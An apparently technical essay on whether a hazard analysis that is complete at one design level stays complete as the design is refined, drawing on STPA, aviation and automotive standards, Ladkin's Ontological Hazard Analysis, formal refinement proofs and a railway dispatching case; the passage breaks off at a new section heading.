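# Whether a complete hazard analysis stays complete as a design is refined

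## Losses, hazards and levels of design

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out, before a system enters service, how it could cause serious harm. Engineers list the outcomes the system must not cause, then the system conditions that lead to those outcomes, and write requirements that rule out those conditions. The requirements then pass down through the design, from the purpose of the whole aircraft or chemical plant to its architecture, then to single components, and finally to circuits and lines of code.

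Engineers do the first hazard analysis early, while the design is still easy to change. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, cites a 1984 estimate that 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage. At that stage the system may be a few pages of text and a sketch, but the finished system can have thousands of parts that were never on the sketch. Whether a hazard list once declared complete still covers the finished design is an old problem. It arises even for a water tank, and it has become more pressing for components that get their behaviour from training on data, because no engineer laid out their internal parts.

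### Basic terms

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders have agreed is unacceptable, such as a death or a collision. Leveson and Thomas give examples ranging from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction, and they advise analysts to write down any loss they leave out on purpose.

A hazard is a state of the system that, together with some worst-case conditions in the surroundings, leads to a loss. This definition separates the part of an accident that designers control from the part they do not. At a nuclear power station, the wind and the distance to the nearest town affect whether anyone dies, but the engineers can control only the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. States that the system needs in order to do its job do not count as hazards. An aircraft in flight could crash, but it has to fly to do its job, so the hazard is instead defined as two aircraft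 being closer together than the minimum separation. A hazard also differs from a component failure, and Leveson (2012) points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that either can occur without the other.

Analysts choose where to draw the system boundary, and Leveson calls that choice arbitrary. If the boundary encloses only a chemical plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release. If it also encloses the surrounding district, the analysis covers houses built too close to the plant, which a zoning authority can regulate. Writers also differ on what counts as a hazard. In *A Tutorial on Varieties of Possibility Analysis* (2025), Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher long at the University of Bielefeld, counts a severe thunderstorm as an environmental hazard, whereas for Leveson and Thomas the hazard is the effect of the weather on the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas's narrower usage suits a question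 about design levels because designers can pass requirements down only to things they control.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which states what the system must or must not do to prevent the hazard. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation". The constraint does not specify how to keep the aircraft apart. Leveson and Thomas think that naming a collision-avoidance device at this point would risk ruling out better solutions.

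A level is a description of the system in one vocabulary and at one degree of detail, such as purpose, architecture or code. Refinement is the step from one level to a more detailed one that should be consistent with it. Leveson and Thomas refine the hazard "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. They identify deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten sub-hazards under these headings. These include too little deceleration on landing and any deceleration after V1, the speed in the take-off run beyond which the crew should no longer try to stop.

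Decomposition means dividing a system or a requirement into parts and assigning the parts to components. According to Leveson's 1995 definition, which Ladkin quotes, the idea of a system presupposes that its goals can be defined and that it can be separated into components whose interactions can be described. Decomposition rests on this assumption, which engineers seldom state.

Analysts can derive a component's hazards from those of the whole system, but not the reverse. Leveson's example is an automatic door. Considered alone, the door has one obvious hazard, which is closing on a person. In a burning building, failing to open is also a hazard. In a train, so is opening between stations, which analysts would not find by studying the door alone. Analysts who start from the train identify six hazardous door behaviours. They also find that two constraints conflict, because the door must open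 only when the train is stopped properly at a platform, but passengers must be able to get out in an emergency anywhere along the line.

Traceability is the set of recorded links between a requirement, the hazard it comes from and the design element that meets it. People sometimes get these links wrong. For example, the *STPA Handbook* links brakes that come on during a normal take-off to sub-hazard 4.6 (too little acceleration) in a table, but to 4.5 (lopsided acceleration) in the text below it. This error is harmless, but a link is evidence only that someone once made a connection, and a hazard that nobody thought of has no links to check.

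### How practice moves down the levels

Civil aviation has a long, formal chain. Its current guidance is in two companion documents from SAE International. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers development, and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, covers the accompanying safety assessments.

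The first step is an aircraft-level functional hazard assessment. Experts list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the ground, and fill in a table with the ways each function can fail, the phase of flight, the effects and the possible mitigations. They grade each failure condition on a scale that Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers* gives as Catastrophic, Hazardous, Major, Minor and No Safety Effect. A preliminary aircraft safety assessment then tests the aircraft's proposed architecture against those conditions.

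Analysts repeat the same two steps one level down, for each system, such as wheel braking. They run a system-level functional hazard assessment on the system's own functions. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they examine the system's architecture and derive requirements for its items, which are pieces of hardware or software with well-defined interfaces. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, DO-178C then applies to the software and DO-254 to the electronic hardware. Engineers afterward verify the items, then the systems and finally the aircraft.

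Leveson and Thomas reproduce a sample requirement from the earlier edition of ARP4761, under which loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. They doubt that anyone can ensure such a figure once software controls the brakes, because the approach dates from a time when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates.

The top level of the analysis is the least firmly grounded. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a gap analysis by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, observes that functional hazard assessment depends mainly on expert judgement, that ARP4761A offers very little detail on how to identify the functions, and that different experts often derive different ones. A mistake at this level carries down to the lower levels, since engineers can rigorously test and verify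 a design against the wrong requirements. Analysts therefore revisit the assessments when new information arrives or the architecture has to change. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US regulator, the FAA, on how manufacturers can show compliance, also covers identifying failure conditions below the top level, starting with the airplane, then the system, then the equipment.

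Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, whose second edition dates from 2018. Here "item" has almost the opposite meaning, the system or group of systems that provides a function of the whole vehicle, such as emergency braking. Engineers define the item, combine its possible malfunctions with driving situations, and rate each combination for severity, for how often the situation occurs and for how well the people involved could control it. The ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or the combination needs an integrity level, from A up to D. From the hazardous combinations the engineers derive safety goals, for example that the car must not brake hard at speed without cause. They refine these goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical safety requirements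 based on the system design, and finally into separate hardware and software requirements.

A hazard analysis can be complete under ISO 26262 and still omit hazards outside the standard's scope. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It excludes electric shock, fire, heat and similar dangers unless a malfunction of safety-related electronics directly causes them, so an engineer following it might never consider whether a cable could electrocute a mechanic. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

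System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step hazard analysis method that starts from losses and works down through a model of who controls what. It is not specific to any one industry.

1. The analysts name the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, because a long list makes gaps harder to see.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, commands, feedback and the process under control. It starts out coarse, with a flight crew and some automation, and gains detail as the analysts zoom in: first a brake control unit, later an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller inside that unit.
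3. For each command they look for contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They write scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe command would have no effect.

Analysts list the hazards in the first step but usually add sensors and actuators to the model only in the fourth. To allow for this, Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe command to trace to a hazard. An analyst who finds one that doesn't should suspect a missing hazard and reopen the list. This check is useful, but it finds only gaps that show up as unsafe commands. As they acknowledge, a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relations, such as which components are next to each other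 or how a fire would spread.

### The completeness question

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) reduces the concern to two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He calls these the completeness question and argues that analysts cannot answer it with the common methods of hazard analysis.

One of those methods is HAZOP, which a division of the chemical company ICI developed in 1963. A HAZOP team chooses a representation of the system, identifies the objects in it and their attributes, and considers what would follow if an attribute went beyond its intended range. The analysis therefore depends on the representation, and choosing a good one takes experience. Another method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and what it does in each case. Ladkin finds that there is still no generally agreed way to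 show that such a list is complete. He tried and failed to get the committee behind IEC 60812:2018, the international standard for the method, to write something about this.

Ladkin (2016) nevertheless thinks completeness is attainable in a restricted sense. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, he finds it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysis teams spend so much of their time discussing it. He advises stating an objective criterion, showing that the list contains every hazard that meets it, and then trying to characterise what the criterion leaves out. This gives relative completeness, which is completeness with respect to a stated loss list, vocabulary or model rather than the world.

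Ladkin's own criterion is a vocabulary. For a railway, the analysts fix the types of object, which are trains and blocks (sections of track), and the relations between them. A train is in exactly one block, or in two adjacent blocks while it crosses from one to the other. The basic safety principle is that two distinct trains are never in the same block. Such a language contains infinitely many sentences, but many of them describe the same situation, and sometimes there are few enough distinct situations for people to go through them all and mark the dangerous ones. Ladkin reports that Bielefeld researchers did this for a single-track line, and that the work ended in program code for a dispatching protocol guaranteed to meet the safety principle.

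A train on that line can still hit a fallen tree, and a helicopter can still drop its load on the track. Ladkin acknowledges that a vocabulary of trains and blocks cannot express either event, so even the most careful analyst could not put them on the list. He considers this an effective limit for many engineering tasks, since railway engineers do not plan helicopter routes. That division of labour seems fair, but it does not settle who is responsible for hazards such as fallen trees.

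Leveson and Thomas describe STPA's four types of unsafe command as provably complete. This is plausible for the types, but it does not guarantee that the analysts have put every relevant command on the diagram or thought of every context.

The loss list limits a completeness claim as much as the vocabulary does, and engineers cannot settle on technical grounds what belongs on it. Leveson writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree it is important to avoid. Sometimes an authority decides for them, as when the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including an accident that produces a nuclear yield. Taylor writes in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, that the analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which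 nobody has yet investigated.

Ladkin recounts that in 2010 Daniel Jackson applied formal analysis to an example in one of Leveson's books and concluded that its hazard analysis was incomplete. Jan Sanders then worked through the example with Ladkin's method and found features that Jackson had missed too. Ladkin is not a neutral judge of his own method, but the episode is decent evidence that competent people easily miss things, since this was a textbook example and a second expert who was looking for gaps still left some.

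### Coverage, sufficiency and exhaustiveness

Suppose a hazard list is complete at level *n*, relative to a stated loss list and the vocabulary of that level. If engineers then refine the design to level *n* + 1, is the list still complete at the new level?

Saying that an analysis "still holds" after a refinement can mean at least three things. The distinction is this report's own, and safety engineers have no standard names for these meanings.

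- Coverage: every dangerous state at the lower level falls under some hazard already listed above.
- Sufficiency: the lower-level requirements, with the stated assumptions, jointly guarantee the higher-level constraint.
- Exhaustiveness: the analysts have identified every way of reaching the listed hazards at the lower level.

In an invented example, an open water tank stands in a loft above an archive. The owner names a single loss, damage to the archive from the tank overflowing, and excludes leaks and burst pipes, which are the plumber's responsibility. The upper-level description contains one quantity, the height *h* of the water. The tank's rim is at 2.00 m, so the hazard is *h* > 2.00 m and the safety constraint is *h* ≤ 2.00 m. The list of one hazard is complete for that loss and that description.

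The engineers refine the tank's design to include a sensor, a controller and an electric valve on the inlet pipe. A state *s* at the new level includes the true height *h*, the sensor reading, what the controller is doing, the position of the valve and the voltage on its metal casing. The corresponding upper-level state, α(*s*), keeps only *h*.

Any detailed state in which water runs over the rim falls under the listed hazard, because α(*s*) has *h* > 2.00 whatever the sensor and valve are doing. This follows without examining the valve, because a hazard is defined as a state of the whole system, with no mention of causes. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against entries such as "brake failure" because they narrow the later search. The tank example suggests another reason to avoid such entries, since a list of part failures would go out of date whenever the parts changed.

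Sufficiency takes an argument. Let the controller have to send the command to shut within 1 second of a reading of 1.80 m, and let the valve have to shut fully within 9 seconds of the command and stay shut. Assume that the water starts below 1.80 m, enters only through this valve, and rises by no more than 1 cm per second. Assume also that the sensor reads true. After the water passes 1.80 m it can then rise for at most 10 seconds, which gives

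*h* ≤ 1.80 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.90 m,

and the constraint holds with 10 cm to spare. The form of the argument is *R* ∧ *A* ⇒ *C*: the requirements on the parts and the assumptions together imply the constraint.

The argument fails without the assumption about the sensor. If the float sticks at 1.50 m, the controller never receives a reading of 1.80 m and never sends the command. The archive then gets wet even though the controller and the valve have both met their requirements. Engineers can make true readings a requirement on the sensor, but meeting it will depend on some condition outside the sensor, perhaps that limescale does not build up on the float. Eventually the argument reaches a domain assumption, a statement about the surroundings on which a requirement relies. Formal methods can prove the implication, but that proof does not show whether *A* is true.

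To keep the analysis complete, the analyst has to search for causes again after the design is refined. At the upper level, the tank can overflow in only one way, when more water comes in than goes out for too long. This is still true after the refinement, but it is too general to be useful. The float can now stick, a wire can break, the controller can hang, grit can hold the valve open, or a caretaker can switch it to manual. A power cut could disable the sensor and the controller and leave the valve open all at once, which an analyst who examines the parts one by one may well overlook. None of these causes could be described in the terms used at the upper level.

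A sufficiency argument gives the search some structure. If *R* and *A* together rule out overflow, every overflow must involve a breached requirement or a false assumption. The analysts therefore have a complete set of headings, but they still have to find out what belongs under each. One way is to use the third and fourth steps of STPA. The third identifies failures of control, such as a command to shut that does not come, comes too late or stops too soon, and the fourth looks for the reasons for each. The results will be complete only relative to the new vocabulary, which has the single word "controller" for what is, one level further down, several hundred lines of code that can hang in ways of their own.

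The electric valve also brings a danger unrelated to overflow. Its cable carries mains voltage beside a wet tank, and worn insulation can make the casing live and kill a caretaker who touches it. The owner never listed that loss. If the water stands at 1.20 m when this happens, α(*s*) is an ordinary state classed as safe at the upper level, and no listed hazard covers the dangerous state *s* below. The listed hazards still cover overflow by definition, but they no longer cover every danger once the engineers choose this valve.

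A longer loss list would have helped, but only in part. If the owner had listed injury to people from the start, the shock would have been a known kind of loss. The upper-level hazards would still have omitted it, because a description that contains only a water level has no state for a live casing. But the longer list would have given somebody a reason to look again once the valve appeared in the design. Even then, an STPA team could easily miss the danger, since every command to the valve may be correct and well timed while the casing is live. An electrician looking at the wiring would probably see it within a minute and ask for the casing to be earthed. No requirement about water leads to earthing, and a mechanical float valve would not have needed it. Engineers call this a derived requirement, one that arises from a design decision and does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement.

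## Proving that requirements carry down: formal refinement

For the water tank, one line of arithmetic showed that the requirements on the parts keep the water below the rim. For a larger design, engineers can write each level as a mathematical model and prove that the detailed model never does anything that the abstract one rules out. Computer scientists call this formal refinement, and it provides the best argument that a complete hazard analysis stays complete. Ladkin argues that if engineers begin with a description simple enough to be almost obviously correct, and prove every later step, the completeness question concerns only that first description.

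Ladkin had seen this work in telecommunications. In the mid-1990s his group verified the Radio Link Protocol for mobile phones. They first described it as a queue, with one operation to add an item and another to remove the item at the front. Dirk Henkel then added detail in small steps until the description matched the protocol, and proved by hand that each step refined the one before. The proofs were about 100 pages long. Almost every computer science student learns to specify a queue in the first semester, and Ladkin warns that other systems may not have such an easy starting point.

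### What a refinement proof preserves

A behaviour of a model is a sequence of states that the model allows. As in the tank example, let α map each detailed state to its abstract counterpart. The detailed model refines the abstract one if, for every behaviour *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … of the detailed model, the sequence α(*s*₀), α(*s*₁), α(*s*₂), … is a behaviour of the abstract model.

A model can have infinitely many behaviours, so engineers usually prove this one step at a time. They show that every starting state of the detailed model maps to a starting state of the abstract model, and that every step the detailed model can take maps either to a step of the abstract model or to no change. They have to allow for "no change" because one abstract step often corresponds to several detailed ones. For example, the tank's controller can send its command while the height of the water stays the same.

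Now let *H* be the set of hazardous abstract states, and suppose that no behaviour of the abstract model ever enters *H*. The detailed model is then safe in the same sense:

1. Take any behaviour *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … of the detailed model.
2. By refinement, α(*s*₀), α(*s*₁), α(*s*₂), … is a behaviour of the abstract model.
3. No behaviour of the abstract model contains a state in *H*, so none of the states α(*sᵢ*) is in *H*.
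4. Therefore the detailed model never enters a state that maps into *H*.

This works for any property of the form "this never happens", whatever the size of the models. Refinement also holds across several steps, so if the code refines the architecture and the architecture refines the statement of purpose, then the code refines the statement of purpose.

A proof of this kind establishes sufficiency within the model. It also provides much of what exhaustiveness requires, because it rules out every route to the hazard in the detailed model, including routes no analyst thought to list. It does not establish coverage. A state in which the valve casing is live still maps to an ordinary safe state, so the refinement proof succeeds even though the caretaker could get a shock.

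### Properties that refinement can lose

Some properties fail to carry down even when both models can express them. For example, a hypothetical terminal stores a secret bit and displays a bit. In the abstract model, the display can show 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so someone watching the screen learns nothing about the secret. An engineer then refines the terminal so that it always displays the secret. The old terminal's display could already happen to match the secret, so every behaviour of the new terminal was possible for the old one, and the refinement is valid. But anyone can now read the secret off the screen.

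Detecting the leak requires comparing what the terminal displays when the secret is 0 with what it displays when the secret is 1, because no single behaviour reveals it. Clarkson and Schneider (2008) named requirements of this kind hyperproperties, in a paper titled *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of behaviours, and a system has the property if all its behaviours belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's behaviours is one of them.

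Refinement can remove behaviours that a hyperproperty depends on. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that hyperproperties are not always closed under subsets, so a secure system can have an insecure refinement. An ordinary refinement proof is therefore not enough for engineers who need confidentiality. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement is valid for a class they call safety hyperproperties. Mantel (2001) proposed special refinement operators that preserve information flow properties, which are security requirements that restrict where information may go.

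The same difficulty affects some requirements that don't involve secrets. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight on loss of wheel braking applies to the proportion of flights on which the brakes fail, so no single flight can satisfy or violate it. A refinement could raise this proportion by removing some of the successful flights and keeping all the failures. In a later version of their paper, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give service level agreements, such as promises of an average response time, as another example of a hyperproperty.

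Refinement proofs also don't cover behaviour that the detailed model omits. If the model of the tank has no state for a stuck float, the float works in every behaviour the model describes, and the proof succeeds. Leaving faults out even makes the proof easier, because there are fewer behaviours to map. Adding a stuck float to the model and retrying the proof is a good way to find out whether the design tolerates the fault, but engineers have to think of the fault first.

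### Ontological Hazard Analysis

Ladkin designed a hazard analysis method around formal refinement, with the aim of confining human judgement to a level where people can exercise it well. He and two colleagues describe the method, Ontological Hazard Analysis, in a paper on systems with electronic and programmable parts. According to Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, it goes as follows:

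1. The analysts choose a small formal language, Level 0, with names for a few objects, their properties and the relations between them.
2. They enumerate the statements that the language can express, counting logically equivalent statements once. There must be few enough for engineers to consider them all.
3. Everyone involved agrees on which statements are safety requirements. These are the safety postulates, and the negation of a safety postulate is a hazard.
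4. The analysts extend the language to describe the system in more detail. They write meaning postulates, which express the old terms in the new language.
5. They translate the safety postulates into the new language, add further requirements where the design needs them, and prove that the new level guarantees the old one.

Stuphorn and colleagues repeat the last two steps until they reach source code, or an architecture that they can assess with ordinary risk analysis. They acknowledge that choosing the first language takes skill and that the whole method depends on the choice. They consider the effort acceptable. One of their analyses, on the security of software downloads to cars, took 18 person-months.

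### Train dispatching, from first principles to code

The single-track railway mentioned earlier is the most complete example. German railways outside state ownership can run trains without signals on lightly used lines. A dispatcher and the train crews exchange messages, and the dispatcher must make sure a section of track is free before letting a train enter it. The rules are in the FV-NE, which is part of German administrative law. The fullest account of the analysis is Sieker's doctoral dissertation, *Systemanforderungsanalyse von Bahnbetriebsverfahren mit Hilfe der Ontological Hazard Analysis* (2010).

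**Level 0.** The first language has two types of object, vehicles and blocks, and three relations between them. For train 1 and a given block, *in*₁ means that the train is in the block. *C*₁ means that it may occupy the block under central responsibility, the normal timetabled case. *L*₁ means that it may occupy the block under local responsibility, as on special runs where the driver proceeds on sight.

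Three statements can be true or false in 2³ = 8 combinations. A rule can allow or forbid each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for one train. Analysts didn't have to read all 256, because every rule is equivalent to one or more simple clauses of the form "if this and this, then that", which they can judge separately. Each of the three statements can appear in a clause as it stands, negated or not at all, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26 clauses, excluding the empty clause. These are presumably the "couple of dozen" statements that Stuphorn and colleagues say they considered.

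The figure of 256 covers one train, but a collision involves two. Two trains give six statements and 2⁶⁴ possible rules, about 18 billion billion. There are only 3⁶ − 1 = 728 clauses, so the enumeration is still feasible. Sieker gives the results for clauses with one or two conditions and reports in a single sentence that longer clauses add nothing new. For three or more trains, he argues that a single track is one-dimensional, so any dangerous interaction reduces to one between two trains.

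The result is six safety postulates. In the last three, trains 1 and 2 are different trains.

| Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C*₁ ⇒ ¬*L*₁ | A train with central permission for a block does not also have local permission |
| *in*₁ ∧ ¬*L*₁ ⇒ *C*₁ | A train in a block without local permission has central permission |
| *in*₁ ∧ *C*₁ ⇒ ¬*L*₁ | A train in a block with central permission does not have local permission |
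| *L*₁ ⇒ ¬*C*₂ | If one train has local permission for a block, no other train has central permission |
| *in*₁ ⇒ ¬*C*₂ | If one train is in a block, no other train has central permission |
| *C*₁ ⇒ ¬*C*₂ | If one train has central permission for a block, no other train has it |

Two of the six postulates are redundant, but harmlessly so. The postulate *in*₁ ∧ *C*₁ ⇒ ¬*L*₁ only adds a condition to *C*₁ ⇒ ¬*L*₁. The postulate *in*₁ ⇒ ¬*C*₂ follows from the others, because a train in the block must have local or central permission, and either one rules out central permission for another train. Together the postulates imply that two trains can be in the same block only if both have local permission and are therefore running on sight.

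At Level 1, a block becomes either a stretch of open line between two reporting stations or a track inside a station. The meaning postulates express "the train is in the block" in these terms. Substituting both kinds of block into each of the six postulates produces 12 postulates and requires no new judgement about what is dangerous.

**Level 2.** The language gains terms for asking for clearance, receiving it and being refused it, and for the fact that the dispatcher knows of no obstruction. Sieker describes a journey from one station to the next as a state machine, a diagram of states and the permitted steps between them. Stuphorn and colleagues count two new safety postulates at this level:

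- If the dispatcher knows of no obstruction and has given clearance, the train may occupy the block under central responsibility.
- If one train has clearance for a block, no other train gets clearance for it in either direction.

The new hazards are the negations of these postulates. In one, a train has clearance and nobody knows of an obstruction, but the conditions for occupying the block are not met. In the other, two trains have clearance for the same block at the same time.

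The proofs that Level 2 guarantees Level 0 are short. To show that two trains never both have central permission for a block, Sieker starts with a train that has it. By a meaning postulate, this train has clearance, so by the new safety postulate the other train does not. By the meaning postulate again, the other train therefore has no central permission.

At least one hand proof in the dissertation contains an error. The printed proof of the rule *L*₁ ⇒ ¬*C*₂ begins by assuming ¬*L*₁, the opposite of the rule's condition. The rule still holds at Level 2, but only trivially, because no train in the state machine ever has local permission. The special runs in the Level 0 language are no longer in the model. A normal train is then protected from a special run only if the dispatcher treats the special run as an obstruction. Sieker adds this condition to a later model of the line.

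Sieker adds a safety axiom that Stuphorn and colleagues do not count, which requires that nothing happens except the steps in the diagram. He notes that this looks like a reliability requirement, but he includes it among the safety axioms because the whole analysis depends on it. Most people who write refinement proofs rely on the same assumption without writing it down.

**Level 3.** Clearance now depends on messages, which can be a request for clearance, a clearance, a refusal or a notice of arrival. A train has clearance once the dispatcher has sent a clearance and the crew has received it correctly. Messages can also arrive garbled, which leads Sieker to identify a hazard that could not be described at the higher levels. Suppose two trains are bound for the same station and the dispatcher clears one, but the message arrives with the other train's number. The wrong train may then enter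 a section that nobody has checked. If the trains have different destinations, the mismatch prompts a query that reveals the error.

A collision that results from this still involves two trains in one block, so the Level 0 list covers it. But the analysts could find this cause only after they had introduced messages. The same was true of the water tank.

Sieker also found gaps in the law when he matched the state machine's steps to paragraphs of the FV-NE. Three steps had no corresponding paragraph, including one that concerns what the crew should do if an obstruction appears after the train has set off.

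Phil Thornley of SparkSure implemented the driver's and the dispatcher's roles in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. SPARK programmers annotate each procedure with the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. For example, the procedure that sends a request for clearance may run only in state *s*₀ and must end in state *s*₁. Stuphorn and colleagues report proofs that the code fulfils its annotations, and that the annotations fulfil the Level 3 description.

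The code has no step for an obstruction that appears during the journey. Sieker explains that a program could not detect one, especially on the model railway intended for the tests. Leaving it out is legitimate in a refinement, because a detailed model may have fewer behaviours than the abstract one. Removing the event from the model simplifies the proof, but a tree can still fall on the line.

Stuphorn and colleagues conclude that the logic of the program carries no residual risk. The remaining risk comes from the compiler, the hardware, the communications and the people, including whether they use the system as intended. This helps assessors, because they can estimate the failure rate of a radio or a computer from other projects but have no good way to estimate the chance of an undiscovered flaw in a new protocol. The conclusion also depends on an idealised view of people, since Sieker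 analyses dispatchers and drivers as perfect robots who always follow the rules, and argues that computers could take over their communication.

None of the safety postulates requires a train to move. Sieker points out in *OHA-Beispiel*, a book chapter on the same case, that a railway on which every train stays at its first station would be safe but useless. He therefore checked separately that trains arrive, using SPIN, a program that searches every reachable state of a model. He listed 25 starting arrangements of four trains and five stations, reduced them to the ten that needed checking, and found that every train reached its destination in all ten. Mantel notes that refinement normally preserves properties of this kind, but here the top level did not include a requirement that trains arrive.

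### What the first language cannot express

Suppose a train with central permission derails in its block on a broken rail. In the Level 0 language this is *in*₁ ∧ *C*₁, the normal state of a train on its way. The language has only vehicles and blocks, so it cannot express a person on the track, a train that takes a curve too fast, or a fire in a carriage. All of these can kill passengers or bystanders, but each maps to a state that the six postulates allow, and the proof from Level 0 down to the code remains correct.

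Sieker accepts this limit and says the method can guarantee only "(relative) completeness". He counts a tree falling in front of a train as a hazard that no operating procedure can fully exclude. The narrow scope suits a dispatching protocol, but the same six postulates would be inadequate as the hazard list for the railway.

A richer first language would express more of these dangers, but it would soon make the enumeration impractical. Adding one relation between trains and blocks raises the number of statements about two trains from six to eight, and the number of clauses from 728 to 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560. Many of these would be easy to dismiss, and software could remove some, but Ladkin's method needs people to consider every statement and agree on it. The vocabulary therefore has to be small for completeness to be checkable, which means it leaves out most of the world.

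### A car's communications bus

Stuphorn's own case shows roughly how much a first vocabulary can leave out. He analysed a generic communications bus, the shared network that connects the sensors, computers and actuators in a car. The initial description had 14 elements, made up of three types of object (network interfaces, wiring and transmissions), ten properties (such as the deadline of a transmission) and one relation.

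To find deviations, Stuphorn combined each of the 14 elements with 13 HAZOP guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late". Of the 182 combinations, 59 were meaningful. He then tried to write each deviation in the vocabulary of the description. For example, "Information is reversely transmitted" becomes a formula in which the output of an interface is the inverse of its input. This made duplicates easier to spot and showed which deviations the vocabulary could not express.

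In the first iteration, only 19 of 59 (32.2%) were expressible. Stuphorn used the other 40 to decide what to add to the vocabulary. The first refinement added 3 objects, 21 properties and 1 relation, and the share rose to 84.25%. The second added 14 properties and 1 relation, and the share reached 95.03%. By then the vocabulary had grown from 14 elements to 54.

So about two thirds of the meaningful deviations in the first round lay outside the initial vocabulary. If the analysts had only listed every statement possible in that vocabulary, their list would have been complete in that vocabulary but would have missed most of the deviations they could already describe in ordinary German or English. The engineers knew about problems such as missing cable shielding before their formal language had a word for shielding.

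No whole number of deviations out of 59 gives the later figure of 84.25%, so the list of deviations must have changed along with the vocabulary. The figure of 95.03% is a share of the deviations found using the guide words, which could be a small part of what can go wrong with a real bus. The analysis did produce a usable fault tree of about 150 nodes, in which each failure branches into its possible causes. Students built the tree as an exercise, and Stuphorn and colleagues say they would not necessarily trust it.

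The train case shows the same thing on a smaller scale. At Level 2, Sieker combined nine relations with 11 guide words and marked several of the resulting hazards as impossible to express in the language, including a train running the wrong way through a section. After adding messages, he concluded that the procedure prevents nearly all of these hazards if everyone follows it.

These results weaken Ladkin's claim that the completeness question concerns only the first description. The claim holds for the postulates in that description, because refinement preserves them. But each new level brings new objects, and Sieker writes that the analysts must decide again at each level which of them belong to the system and which to its surroundings. Ladkin's method allows for this in practice by including a HAZOP or a similar search at every level as well as the proofs.

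### Combining STPA with refinement

More recent work also pairs a hazard search with a refinement proof at each level, but uses STPA for the search. In 2013, Colley and Butler combined STPA with Event-B, a modelling language designed for stepwise refinement. Engineers using Event-B describe a system as a set of events, each with conditions that must hold before it can occur. Howard and colleagues published a similar combination in 2019. Salehi Fathabadi, Hoang and Butler write in *SHARCS* that these earlier methods analysed a system at a single level of abstraction and did not scale well.

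SHARCS, which the group described in full in a 2025 journal article, repeats the same cycle at every level. The analysts draw a diagram of the people and components, showing the actions they can take. They examine each action much as an STPA team examines a command. They then model the actions in Event-B, run through scenarios to check that the model behaves as intended, and use theorem provers to check that it satisfies the safety or security constraint. If the proof fails, they change the design or the model. Finally, they propose components to enforce the constraint and examine those components in the next cycle.

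Their main example is Tokeneer, an access control system for a secure room. The top level specifies that users enter and leave and that only authorised users may enter, but not how the system keeps others out. The next level introduces a secure door, and further levels add a lock, an alarm, a card and a fingerprint check. The task of checking authorisation moves from the door to the lock, then to the card, then to the fingerprint check. The analysts link each component's failures to failures at the level above.

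"No unauthorised person is ever in the room" is a property of single behaviours, so refinement preserves it. Confidentiality of the secrets in the room is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of behaviours, so an ordinary refinement proof would not settle it. The proof about who is in the room also depends on what the model assumes about people, because a stranger can slip in behind an authorised user who opens the door. The analysts can build a barrier that prevents this or assume that authorised users keep strangers out. If they assume it, the theorem applies to the real room only if the users do keep strangers out.

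Analysts using SHARCS don't claim to have enumerated every statement, as they would with Ontological Hazard Analysis, but they search for hazards again whenever a component appears. That should catch many dangers that a refinement proof alone would miss. But the search is biased, because analysts find a component's failures by negating its purpose. A fingerprint reader that identifies everyone correctly but gives them an electric shock has fulfilled its purpose, so analysts would need another reason to include electrical safety.

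A train's safety also depends on different subsystems working together, often with different people responsible for them. In *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety*, Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel (2025) propose a method for this called SafePAM. It extends STPA with promise theory to describe formally how one subsystem's safety depends on what others undertake to do, and it refines that description step by step. This could help with fallen trees and other dangers that a model's vocabulary barely covers, because writing down a dependency makes someone responsible for dealing with them.

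In all these methods, people still have to turn an informal analysis into a formal model. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues leave automatic translation of their diagrams into Event-B to future work. While the translation is done by hand, an analyst can correctly identify a hazard in the diagram but omit it from the model, and every proof will still succeed.

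## Intent specifications: recording the reason for each requirement

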